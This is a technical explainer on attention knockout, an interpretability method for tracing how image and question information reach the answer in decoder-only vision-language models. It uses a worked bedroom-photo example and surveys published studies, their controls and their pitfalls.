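# Attention knockout: tracing how image and question information combine in decoder-only multimodal language models

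## How a decoder-only model processes an image and a question

Attention knockout is an intervention on a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Researchers block some tokens from receiving information from certain others in chosen layers, then measure how much the answer changes. A large change shows that the blocked path mattered. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how text-only models recall facts. From 2024 on, several groups applied it to multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to find where in the network information from the image and the question combines.

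A decoder-only model processes the image and the question as a single sequence in one stack of layers, then produces the answer token by token. It has no separate component for combining vision with language. Image and question information combine somewhere inside the same layers that handle ordinary text, so it is hard to tell from the model's design how this happens.

This section uses one example, a photo of a bedroom with the question "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" The correct answer is "right". Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took the question from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs. The model is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is old for the field, but it is small, open and simply built,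 and much of the knockout research uses it.

### From the photo to the input sequence

The photo first goes through an image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 patches along each side and 576 in total, and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that each patch can draw on every other patch inside the encoder. The vector for a patch on the door frame may therefore already contain information about the bed beside it before it reaches the language model.

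A small two-layer network, the adapter, then converts each vector to the width that the language model uses. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which builds on the same design, gives that width as 5,120 numbers. The resulting 576 image tokens have the same format as word vectors, but they do not stand for words. Neo and colleagues describe them as "soft prompts" that have no meaning when decoded through the model's vocabulary.

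A tokenizer splits the question into words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. If every word stays whole, the example question has 14 tokens, counting the question mark. An instruction about the form of the answer may follow the question. For short answers, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the line "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

A template surrounds the image and the question. A general system instruction often comes first, followed by the image and then the user's text, with special tokens marking the boundaries. In a sample prompt for Google's Gemma 3 that Ji (2025) prints in *Gemma explained*, one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it after the question, and a third opens the model's turn. The last position of the input is the answer position, and its final state gives the probabilities of the first answer token.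 The token at this position is usually part of the template. In the example of the door and the bed, the position that has to produce "right" therefore starts with no information about the door, the bed or the question, and must get all of it from other positions.

### What one layer computes

The sequence now passes through the layers of the language model, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and 40 in the 13-billion one. (The image encoder has 24 layers of its own, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), but layer numbers in knockout studies refer to the language model.) After each layer the model holds one vector per position, the hidden state. Write h_i(l) for the hidden state of position i after layer l, with h_i(0) as the input vector. Then

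h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + f_i(l)

where a_i(l) is the output of the attention step and f_i(l) the output of the feed-forward step. The layer adds to the old state and does not replace it. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation and bias terms out of this formula, and for the present purpose nothing depends on them.

The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden states from the layer below by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. The query of position i and the key of position j determine how strongly i reads from j:

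score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + M(i, j)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and M is a mask, explained in the next part. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score of position i and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then averages the values v_j using these weights. Another matrix maps the result back to the width of the hidden state, and the sum over all heads is a_i(l).

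Unlike the attention step, the feed-forward step uses only the vector at position i. It multiplies h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the answer position by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "right" has the highest probability, the model answers "right".

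### The causal mask

The mask M(i, j) is 0 when j ≤ i and minus infinity when j > i. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so each position gives zero weight to later positions. Language models use this mask because they are trained to predict the next token, and without it they could copy that token from the input.

Knockout is possible partly because attention is the only way information moves between positions. Everything else in a layer, including the feed-forward step and normalisation, works on one position at a time. If the token "door" comes to hold information about the photo, that information came through an attention edge, the link in one layer by which one position reads from another. An experimenter can therefore control all information flow between image and text by controlling these edges.

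The second is that the 576 image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows them, because the mask gives the question zero weight in every layer. Replacing the question about the door with one about the colour of the curtains leaves the hidden states of the image tokens unchanged in every layer. The model therefore has to pick out the door and the bed later in the sequence, at the positions that attend to the image. For the same reason, a system instruction before the image can never carry visual information.

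### Three paths to the answer

With the mask in place, three kinds of edges matter most for the example.

| Path | What reads what | What it could carry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | Question tokens read image tokens | Where the door is, into the state of "door" or "bed" |
| Question to answer position | The answer position reads question tokens | The two options on offer, and whatever the question tokens took from the photo |
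| Image to answer position | The answer position reads image tokens | Where the door is, straight from the patches |

Visual information can thus reach the answer position by a direct route, in which that position attends to the image tokens, or by a text-mediated route, in which question tokens first attend to the image tokens and the answer position then attends to the question tokens. The text-mediated route needs at least two layers, with the image-to-question step in the earlier one, because a head in layer l operates on the output of layer l−1. If the model uses this route, the image-to-question edges should matter in earlier layers than the question-to-answer edges.

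The answer position needs information about the question from the question tokens, whether or not those tokens also hold visual information. If blocking only the path from the question tokens to the answer position lowers performance, that therefore does not show that visual information travels along it. Showing that also requires evidence about the image-to-question path.

The table is also simplified. Special tokens after the image can attend to both the image and the question and pass on information from them. Question tokens also attend to one another, so information can pass through several tokens in turn. When the model generates more than one token, each new token joins the sequence and can attend to everything before it. Each path also contains many edges. With 14 question tokens, the image-to-question path has 8,064 edges in every layer, or more than 320,000 over 40 layers, and each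 head computes its own weight for each edge.

### Why attention weights are not enough

The model computes an attention weight for every edge, and many studies examine these weights. They are a reasonable place to start, but they don't always show why a token receives attention. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave 80 photos to InternVL2, a model with 76 billion parameters, with the instruction "describe the image". The instruction tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence, yet they received over 60% of the attention from the generated words. This is odd, because the instruction was the same for every photo and the content of the description had to come from the image. Perhaps the instruction tokens had absorbed a summary of the photo in earlier layers, or perhaps the model was just placing attention there that it didn't need elsewhere. The weights fit both explanations,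 so Kaduri and colleagues used knockout to find out more.

The second explanation is plausible, because language models routinely give large weights to a few tokens with little content, such as the marker at the start of the text. These tokens are called attention sinks. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern among image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain patches, mostly in the background, received high weights whether the attending word was "knife" or "cup". Blocking attention from the text to these patches hardly changed performance, while blocking it to an equal number of random patches reduced performance markedly.

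This can happen because, in the attention formula, position i receives the weight times the value from position j, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. Kang and colleagues therefore also measured the length of the weighted vector after the head's output matrix, and on this measure the sink patches contributed much less than other patches. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied four newer models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held between 29% and 77% of the attention that went to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Removing the sinks from these models changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. However, no simple correction for sinks would make the weights reliable in every model. In Gemma 4, which the same researchers tested, the image sinks carry values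 of ordinary size, and removing them did change the output.

An attention weight describes one step inside the network, and even a perfect measure of how much a position receives would not show whether that information affects the model's answer. Later layers may ignore it, or the same information may already be there from another source. An intervention can test whether closing chosen edges changes the answer. We run the model on the bedroom photo and record the probability of "right", then repeat this with the same weights and input but with those edges closed, which only requires setting more entries of the mask to minus infinity. The difference between the two probabilities is an effect of closing those edges.

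Knockout tests whether a path matters but does not show what a hidden state contains. To examine the contents, many of the same studies use the logit lens. Researchers apply the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and see which words are most probable.

### Two designs that change the layer-by-layer picture

LLaVA-1.5 has a simple design. The image enters the language model only once, at the first layer, and the causal mask applies to image tokens as it does to text tokens, so the token for the top-left patch cannot attend to any other patch. Newer models differ in ways that affect how to interpret a result for a given layer.

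Ji explains that image tokens in Gemma 3 attend to each other in both directions, while text keeps the causal mask. The image tokens still cannot attend to the question, but information about the door can spread inside the language model to any image token, including earlier ones. An experiment that blocks only the patches showing the door may therefore miss copies of that information in other image tokens, and this risk grows in later layers.

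Gemma 3 has a further peculiarity. The Gemma Team (2025), in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, states that five of every six layers reach back only 1,024 tokens. One image takes up 256, so a single photo and a short question fit easily. An image that the software splits into five crops does not, and in most layers the answer position then has no edge to the first crop for an experiment to block. (Google's earlier *PaliGemma* goes further than Gemma 3 in opening the mask. According to *PaliGemma* (2024), image tokens there can look ahead at the prompt, so the argument that the image stays the same whatever the question does not hold for that model.)

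Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). For those positions and layers, the formula for h_i(l) gains an extra term from the encoder. Attention remains the only channel between positions, because each addition goes to an image token's own state. But the image tokens don't have all their encoder features until the end of the third layer. If blocking the flow of information from image to question in layer 1 has little effect in Qwen3-VL, part of the reason may be that some of the visual information had not yet been added.

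## How attention knockout blocks a path

When a language model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to combine the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (ownership) at the last position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) designed attention knockout to find the layers where this happens. They took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to see what goes wrong, but they disabled attention edges instead.

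### The original experiment on text

They used two text-only models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion). For each model, they sampled factual queries that it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending to the subject tokens in a window of consecutive layers, 9 in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer. They repeated this with windows throughout the network, and did the same for the remaining tokens, which express the relation.

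Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the prediction's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and the subject later. A finer test on GPT-2 blocked all subject tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if the unblocked token was the last subject token, and otherwise usually lost 50% to 100% of its probability. This fits the causal mask, because the last subject token is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name.

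In 68% of the queries, GPT-2's attention output at the last position, decoded with the logit lens, had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer. Blocking the subject reduced this to 30%.

Geva and colleagues contrast knockout, which shows where information moves, with causal tracing, which shows where it is located. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input and then tests which hidden states restore the original answer. The two methods' results can differ because a question token may hold the position of the door in its hidden state without any later layer reading it there. Blocking the edges that lead away from that token would then change nothing.

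### Closing the edges

The operation itself is one change to the mask M from the attention formula. To stop position r from reading position c in layer l, set

M(r, c) = −∞ in every head of layer l

The causal mask already has this value wherever c comes after r. Knockout adds the same value for chosen positions c at or before r. Position r then gives c no weight and gets nothing from c's value vector. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of distracting images, notes that the model's parameters and all its other attention edges stay unchanged.

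For the photo of the bedroom, an experiment on the path from image to question goes like this:

1. Run the model normally. Record the answer, "right", and its probability p₁.
2. Choose the source S (the 576 image tokens), the target T (the 14 question tokens) and a window of layers.
3. In each layer of the window, set M(r, c) = −∞ for every r in T and every c in S. The row r is the reader, and the column c is what it reads.
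4. Run the model again on the same input and record the new probability p₂ of "right".
5. Compute the relative change, (p₂ − p₁) / p₁.
6. Move the window by one layer and repeat from step 3.

Rows and columns are easy to mix up. In the LLaVA study that supplied the bedroom question, Zhang and colleagues define the mask with readers as rows, but their knockout formula (Equation 7) puts the source in the rows and the target in the columns. Taken literally, the formula stops the image tokens from attending to the question. The causal mask already prevents this, so that knockout could not change any answer. The sentence after the formula correctly says that the target cannot attend to the source, and the drops they report show that they must have run it that way. Geva and colleagues also call the reader the "source" position, the reverse of the usage here.

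Each token must have at least one position it can read, because otherwise the softmax divides zero by zero. A token can normally read itself, so this only becomes a problem when an experiment blocks that edge as well. Implementations also differ in how long the block lasts. *Back to the Question* applies it only while the model processes the prompt. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) can also start it after a set number of generated tokens. Blocking only during the prompt is enough for the first word of an answer, but in a longer reply the later words could read the image again.

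### An example with five tokens

Suppose a head at the answer position can read only five positions: two image tokens with scores 2 and 1, two question tokens with scores 1 and 0, and the answer position itself with score 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 14.83. The table shows the normal weights and two ways of removing the image.

| Position read | Score | Normal weight | Image masked before the softmax | Image weights zeroed after the softmax |
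|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Image token 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Question token 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Question token 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Answer position | 0 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Knockout is the fourth column. The softmax divides by the sum of whatever exponentials remain, so the open positions take over the weight that the image has lost. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive the general rule. If the blocked positions held a total weight B, then each open position k goes from weight A_k to

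A_k / (1 − B)

Here B is 0.68, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of about 3.1. The open positions keep their proportions to one another.

A knockout therefore removes the image tokens' contribution and increases the weights on the other positions. Let G be the amount that a position would add to the score of "right" if the head gave that position all its weight. Suppose G is 3 and 1 for the image tokens, 1 and 1 for the question tokens, and 0 for the answer position. The head normally adds 1.93 to the score, but with the image blocked it adds 0.79. The drop of 1.14 is smaller than the 1.68 that the image tokens contributed, because the larger weights on the question tokens add 0.54.

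Wahba and colleagues split the effect in the same way for real heads:

effect ≈ (sum of A·G over blocked positions) − B / (1 − B) × (sum of A·G over open positions)

The formula is exact in the example because the score depends linearly on the weights. In a network, G is a gradient and the formula is an approximation, though a very good one for a single head. In tests on six vision-language models, the formula and real knockouts ranked the heads almost identically, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 in each model. These tests measured the effect with the logit lens at the head's own layer.

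If the open positions support "right" as strongly, on average, as the blocked ones do, the two terms in the formula cancel. Blocking can then have no effect even when a head takes real evidence from the image.

The last column of the table removes the image without this compensation. The weights add up to 0.32, and the head adds only 0.25 to the score of "right". For a single head, the outputs of the two versions point in the same direction, and the one without compensation is shorter by the same factor of 3.1. But this factor differs between heads, so the layer's summed output can point in different directions in the two versions. Geva and colleagues mention a concurrent method that sets the value vectors of the blocked tokens to zero, and describe it as having the same blocking effect. It stops the same information but leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it matches the calculation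 in the last column.

Rescaling the weights to sum to one can change a result. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) estimates, with and without rescaling, how many tokens a language model must keep reading for its loss to stay within a tolerance. On a question-answering task with the Gemma model, the estimate at a tolerance of 0.1 nats was 32 tokens either way. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a 0.1-nat increase in loss means a drop of about 10% in probability.) At 0.2 nats, the estimate was 8 tokens without rescaling and 32 with it. The pattern differed for other models and settings, so there seems to be no fixed way to convert between results from studies that rescale and those that don't.

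### What gets past a block

A knockout blocks attention edges in certain layers but does not delete information from the model. The information can still reach the answer in several other ways.

Suppose we block the answer position from reading the image in layers 15 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5-13B. If that position already read the door patches in layer 12, its hidden state contains the result. Layers only add to that state, so the result is still there in layer 15 and may last until the final layer. Geva and colleagues list this leakage from earlier layers as a limitation of their method, and it is why they block a run of layers instead of just one. Information can also leak in after layer 23, where the answer position can read the image again.

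Blocking the direct route in all 40 layers would remove both gaps, but image information could still reach the answer position through the text. The token "door" can attend to the image in layer 5, and the answer position can attend to "door" in layer 20, because neither connection is blocked.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), which traces safety judgements in vision-language models, gives a clear example of such a detour. One experiment uses pairs of texts that differ in a single word and measures how much of the gap between the model's two verdicts remains after a block. Blocking the final token from reading the changed word left at least 92% of the gap, even when the block covered all layers at once. This direct edge was redundant because the text after the word had read it in earlier layers, and the final token could still read that text. Blocking the final token from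 reading the later text instead left only 18% to 51% of the gap, and blocking both left 12% to 20%.

How many hidden states a block changes also depends on the target. If the target is the answer position, all earlier positions keep the same hidden states, including any image information in the question tokens, because they cannot attend to the answer position. If the target is the question, the hidden states of the question tokens change from the first blocked layer on, and so do the states of any positions that later attend to them. Besides stopping the direct transfer of image information, blocking image-to-question edges therefore changes the question tokens' queries and keys in later layers. These tokens may then attend to different positions, and the answer position may attend to them more or less than before.

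For these reasons, a null result is weak evidence. Osaka and colleagues include this limit in their definition of the measure. They block the attention edges to the image but keep all previously computed keys and values. If accuracy doesn't fall, they conclude only that blocking this path at this point did not change overall accuracy on these examples. The information may still be present, the model may still use it, and individual answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The block can also cause the model to shift its computation to another path, a separate problem that a later section covers.

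### How the block itself disturbs the model

The opposite error is also possible, since accuracy can fall even when the blocked edges carried nothing the model needed. During training, the model never had a layer in which half the sequence was unreadable, so the rest of the network may process that layer's output badly.

Part of the disturbance comes from the inflated weights. The factor 1 / (1 − B) is harmless when B is small. If the image received 5% of a head's attention, blocking it raises the other weights by about 5%. If the image received 90%, the other weights grow tenfold, and the head passes on a strongly amplified mix of tokens that had received little of its attention. Two blocks with the same number of edges can therefore disturb the model to very different degrees, as can the same block applied in different layers.

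### Attention sinks

This matters most for attention sinks, the low-content tokens that attract large weights. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and a sink absorbs the weight that isn't needed elsewhere. If we add a start-of-text token with a score of 4 and a value of about zero to the five-token example, it takes 79% of the weight and the two image tokens get 15%. Blocking the image tokens then multiplies the other weights by only 1.17, compared with 3.1 without the sink, because most of the freed weight goes to the sink. Blocking the sink instead removes almost no information but multiplies every other weight by 4.7.

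The numbers in this example are not extreme. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the attention of a prompt's last token in six text-only models. Averaged over all layers and heads, between 64% and 80% of it went to the first token of the sequence and the last token itself.

Geva and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiment, where blocking the first position usually hurt the prediction substantially, whichever token was there. They repeated the experiment with that position left open, and the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 had reduced the probability by about 20%, and now reduced it by less than 5%. The smaller drops still peaked in the same layers, so the order of events (relation first, subject later) held up. The whole difference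 shouldn't be counted as disturbance, because in queries that begin with the subject, the first position holds part of the subject's name, and opening it also restores some real information.

In multimodal models the first position usually belongs to the template, so blocking attention to the image or the question does not affect it, but blocking attention to all text before the answer position would. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem when they switch off a head by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. The head can then no longer bring in information from the other positions, but it can still put spare attention on the first token as usual.

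Image tokens can be sinks as well. Blocking them did little harm in LLaVA-1.5-7B, as the previous section reported, but the effect depends on where the freed attention goes. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sink tokens to the other image tokens. The model improved slightly when they did this in selected heads, but when they did it in all heads, it could no longer respond and scored zero on three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, studying image sinks in newer models, changed the sinks' keys so that the sinks stopped attracting attention. In the four models with strong image sinks and full attention, the freed attention went mainly to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and the output hardly changed. Forcing the freed attention onto the image disturbed the output more.

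These results come from different models and edits, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that freed attention is fairly harmless when it goes to another sink and can be destructive when it goes to tokens with content. In a knockout, the softmax distributes the freed weight among the unblocked tokens in proportion to the attention they already have. In a head with a strong text sink, most of the freed weight should therefore go to that sink.

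This protection partly fails in Gemma 4. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited window of the sequence, and after a large image the question is too far from the text sink to reach it. A few image tokens then act as sinks instead. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, between a third and a half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text. Blocking the image in such a model removes both the visual information and the available sinks, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of both losses.

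Sinks may also be useful in some cases. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a mechanism in which tokens that attend to the same sink receive a shared mark, which later layers can use to treat them as a group. Models shrunk with methods that destroyed the sinks were worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. Those methods damaged other structure in the weight matrices too, so this is only suggestive evidence that sinks help.

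### Hidden states outside the normal range

Even if a block spares the sinks, it can push the hidden states to values that later layers rarely receive. Zhang (2026) measured this directly in *Seen but Unsaid*. Each item showed two images, and the model had to match a marked shape in the first to one of four candidates in the second. Zhang identified 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that seemed to do the comparison and blocked the edges through which they attended to the first image.

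On 500 test items, accuracy fell by 17.4 percentage points. Zhang found that in 49% of the items, the intervention had pushed the length of the hidden states outside the range that covers the middle 98% of normal runs. Among the items that stayed within the range, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Most of the overall drop might therefore have come from damage to the hidden states, which makes it weaker evidence that these heads carry the comparison.

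Zhang kept the total attention on the first image fixed and changed only how the heads distributed it among that image's tokens. One version spread it evenly, and another shuffled it. Neither moved weight to other tokens, so the weights on those tokens weren't inflated. On these synthetic shapes, between 94% and 98% of the items now stayed in the normal range. Accuracy fell by 17.2 and 18.2 points respectively across all items, and by 18.0 and 19.3 points among those in the normal range.

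So the heads did matter, and the original figure was about right, but the plain knockout could not have shown this. The small drop of 3.1 points was also misleading, because the items that stay in the range after a block are not a random half. They may well be the ones on which these heads had little effect.

The disturbance also varies between models. The same kind of block lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 22.4 points and pushed only 1.9% of the items out of the range. Spreading attention evenly replaces the relevant patches with an average of the whole image, which may mislead the model more than having nothing. On a task with real photographs, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 32.2 points, compared with 21.2 for the plain block.

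### Controls that separate damage from lost information

The easiest control is to check the code, because a mistake there looks just like a finding. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, had to replace their model's attention function to block edges. They first confirmed that, with nothing blocked, the new version gave almost exactly the same scores as the original, and that the attention weights in each row added up to one.

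The standard control for a knockout experiment is to block the same number of random edges in the same layers. If blocking the patches that show the door reduces the probability of the model's answer by 30%, and blocking the same number of random patches reduces it by 2%, the number of blocked edges cannot explain the difference. In the study of safety verdicts, blocking the 20 most important heads removed 33% to 59% of the gap, while blocking 20 random heads removed 2% to 9% (*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*). Wahba and colleagues blocked chosen heads from reading the image in six models. On one set of captions, this lowered the log-probability of the target word by 0.53 to 1.75 nats, leaving the word with between 59% and 17% of its original probability. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04 nats.

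Blocking an equal number of random patches is not quite enough of a control, since random patches often receive much less attention than the patches under study, and blocking them inflates the other weights less. A stricter control also matches the amount of attention. In the two-image experiment, Zhang compared the 32 heads with ten random sets and with three sets that sent a similar amount of attention to the first image. None of these control sets lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the synthetic shapes by more than 3.6 points. Even a control matched for attention can mislead if the matched tokens are sinks, because blocking attention to sinks often does no harm.

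Random edges are harder to use as a control when the block covers the whole image, because there is no second set of 576 image tokens to compare with and the text is usually much shorter. Moving the window of blocked layers provides a partial control, because the number of blocked edges is the same at every depth. If blocking lowers performance a lot in layers 8 to 12 and not at all in layers 25 to 29, the number of blocked edges alone can't explain the drop. The early layers might still be more fragile in general, or give more attention to the image.

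It is often more informative to block a different kind of edge in the same layers, and to test a task that should not need the path. Khan and colleagues did both with their model Laya, a text-only encoder that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model's decision is read from a marker in front of each option. When they swapped the names to contradict the descriptions, a fine-tuned version still followed the name in 67% of cases. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the other options or the text that the question is about had no effect. With the original names, accuracy was 90.0% under the block and 90.3% without it, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered this accuracy as well.

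The model's accuracy without any image is a useful baseline for judging how large a drop is, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it next to each knockout. On one set of questions about spatial relations, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 99.5% of the time with the image and 25.0% without it. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the image tokens lowered accuracy by 40.5 points, to 59.0%, so the model still had much of the visual information it needed. If a knockout lowered accuracy well below the result without an image, missing visual information could not fully explain the drop. This did not happen on any of the nine datasets the study used for this model.

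Damage is a much less likely explanation when a block improves answers. For each knockout of a distracting image, *Back to the Question* counts how many wrong answers the block corrects and how many correct answers it spoils. Random damage should mostly spoil correct answers. Zhou and colleagues give an example from text, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the model has to prefer one of two words. They switched off attention from a middle or late layer onwards, except for the edges to the first and the current token. With the best starting layer, Llama-3.1's accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They picked that layer after seeing the results, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. But the intervention raised accuracy in all six models they tested, which random damage would be very unlikely to do.

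## Choosing the tokens, the layers and the measure

In the example with the bedroom photo, the experimenter blocks the whole path from the image to the question in several consecutive layers and records the probability of "right". The experimenter could just as reasonably block only the patches that show the door, block the path in every layer at once, or count correct answers instead of recording probabilities. Published studies differ on all these points, so two results about "the path from the image to the question" may come from quite different tests.

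### Image patches, regions and words

Blocking the whole image requires no annotation, but it shows only that the target depends on the image, not on which parts. In their LLaVA study, Zhang and colleagues also split the image, using the object bounding boxes in the GQA dataset. They put patches containing an object mentioned in the question, such as a door or a bed, in one group and all other patches in another. The two groups mattered in different layers.

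Patches exchange information inside the image encoder, so information about an object may spread to patches around it. Neo and colleagues therefore also tested object regions widened by one or two patches on each side. When they blocked attention from LLaVA-1.5's answer position to the object patches alone, in all layers, the model kept 82% of its performance. It kept 67% when they also blocked one ring of neighboring patches, and 68% with two rings. Blocking only the object patches thus missed almost half of the effect. The number of blocked tokens probably doesn't explain the difference, since the second ring added many more tokens but caused no further loss.

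The target, meaning the tokens that are blocked from reading, needs to be chosen with the same care. Neo and colleagues stopped only the answer position from reading the object, and performance dropped most when they did this in middle to late layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter block, in which no token after the image can read the object. In LLaVA models, that block hurt performance in early to middle layers and had almost no effect in later ones. The stricter block also covers the question tokens, which may read the object well before the answer position does. This could explain the different results, though the tasks also differed.

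Knockout can also target smaller groups of tokens, such as the nouns in a description. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked models to choose between two Italian descriptions of a video, one correct and one with a single wrong detail (a girl walks on a carpet, or on a path). They stopped each part of the prompt in turn from attending to the video, and then only the nouns, verbs or prepositions in the two descriptions. Their "question" is just the instruction to choose the correct description, which names nothing in the video. Stopping it from attending to the video raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on spatial details by 0.06 percentage points. This result is not evidence against Zhang and colleagues, because their question tokens include words like "door" and "bed".

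The effects of blocking separate parts of the user text also don't sum to the effect of blocking all of it. For the same model and items, blocking the first description lowered the score by 5.0 points and blocking the second lowered it by 2.6, but blocking the whole user text, which contains both descriptions and the instruction, lowered it by 11.75. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the separate drops totaled 14.9 points, but blocking the whole text lowered the score by only 10.6. Perhaps parts of the prompt can substitute for one another in the first model, while in the second, visual evidence about only one of the two descriptions is more misleading than none.

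### Special tokens as a bypass

If an experiment blocks the question tokens from attending to the image patches but leaves a special marker token between them open, visual information can still reach the question through that token. Similarly, template tokens between the question and the answer position can carry question information to the answer position even when that position is blocked from attending to the question.

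*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* leaves the special tokens unblocked. Its image group contains only image patches, and its text group contains only the words of the query. Preventing the answer position from attending to the query in all layers lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on spatial relations in photographs by only 1.5 points, although other tests in the study indicated that the model takes these answers from the text. Visual information may have passed through the special tokens, or the model may have switched to the direct route from the image to the answer position, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

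*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* instead counts template tokens as part of the text after the image. Blocking the final token from attending to this text, in the windows of layers that matter most, left 32% to 73% of the difference between the safety verdicts on two images. The models, tasks and measures differ from those in *Pathways*, so the treatment of special tokens is only one possible reason for the larger effect.

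A third option is to make special tokens a group of their own. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, separates structural prompt tokens from the words of the task. Osaka and colleagues separately blocked the question tokens and the header tokens, which introduce the model's reply. On a counting task with direct answers, blocking the header tokens from the image caused no observed loss, but blocking the question tokens from it did. The header tokens therefore didn't need direct access to the image, though they may still have carried visual information from the question tokens. Testing this would require a block between the question and the header.

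### Which layers to block

Because information can leak around a block in a single layer, most studies block several layers at once, in one of five ways.

| Layers blocked | Example | What a drop means |
|---|---|---|
| A sliding window | Zhang and colleagues: 9 layers, moved through the model | The target needs the source somewhere in the window |
| Fixed bands | Neo and colleagues: layers 1–10, 5–14, 11–20, 15–24 and 21–31 | The same, in coarser steps |
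| Layer l and everything after it | Osaka and colleagues | Reading before layer l is not enough |
| Everything except a band | Kaduri and colleagues: only layers 20–40 stay open | Reading within the band is not enough |
| All layers | Testa and colleagues | The target needs to read the source in some layer |

The meanings in the last column assume that the block itself doesn't disturb the model, a problem that the previous section covered.

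Sliding-window and cutoff knockouts produce similar-looking curves that have to be interpreted differently. Osaka and colleagues blocked attention from question tokens to image tokens from a cutoff layer l onward in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. On synthetic counting, accuracy fell for every cutoff below about layer 44. The drop at a cutoff of 10 doesn't show that layer 10 itself matters, because the block also covers the 53 layers after it. The informative cutoff is the one where the loss disappears, at about layer 44, because by then the question tokens already hold the image information required for the task.

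Opening only one band of layers tests whether that band is sufficient. When Kaduri and colleagues left attention to the image open only in layers 20 to 40, descriptions stayed close to the originals, so these layers were sufficient. To test whether they are also necessary, an experimenter would have to close them and leave the others open.

Blocking attention in all layers often has a larger effect than blocking any single band, because information can no longer pass in the layers before or after that band. In the test by Neo and colleagues with one ring of neighbors, blocking layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–31 left 100%, 90% and 89% of the performance, respectively. If these losses were independent, blocking all three bands should leave about 80%. Blocking all layers left 67%, which suggests that information blocked in one band can partly reach the answer position through another.

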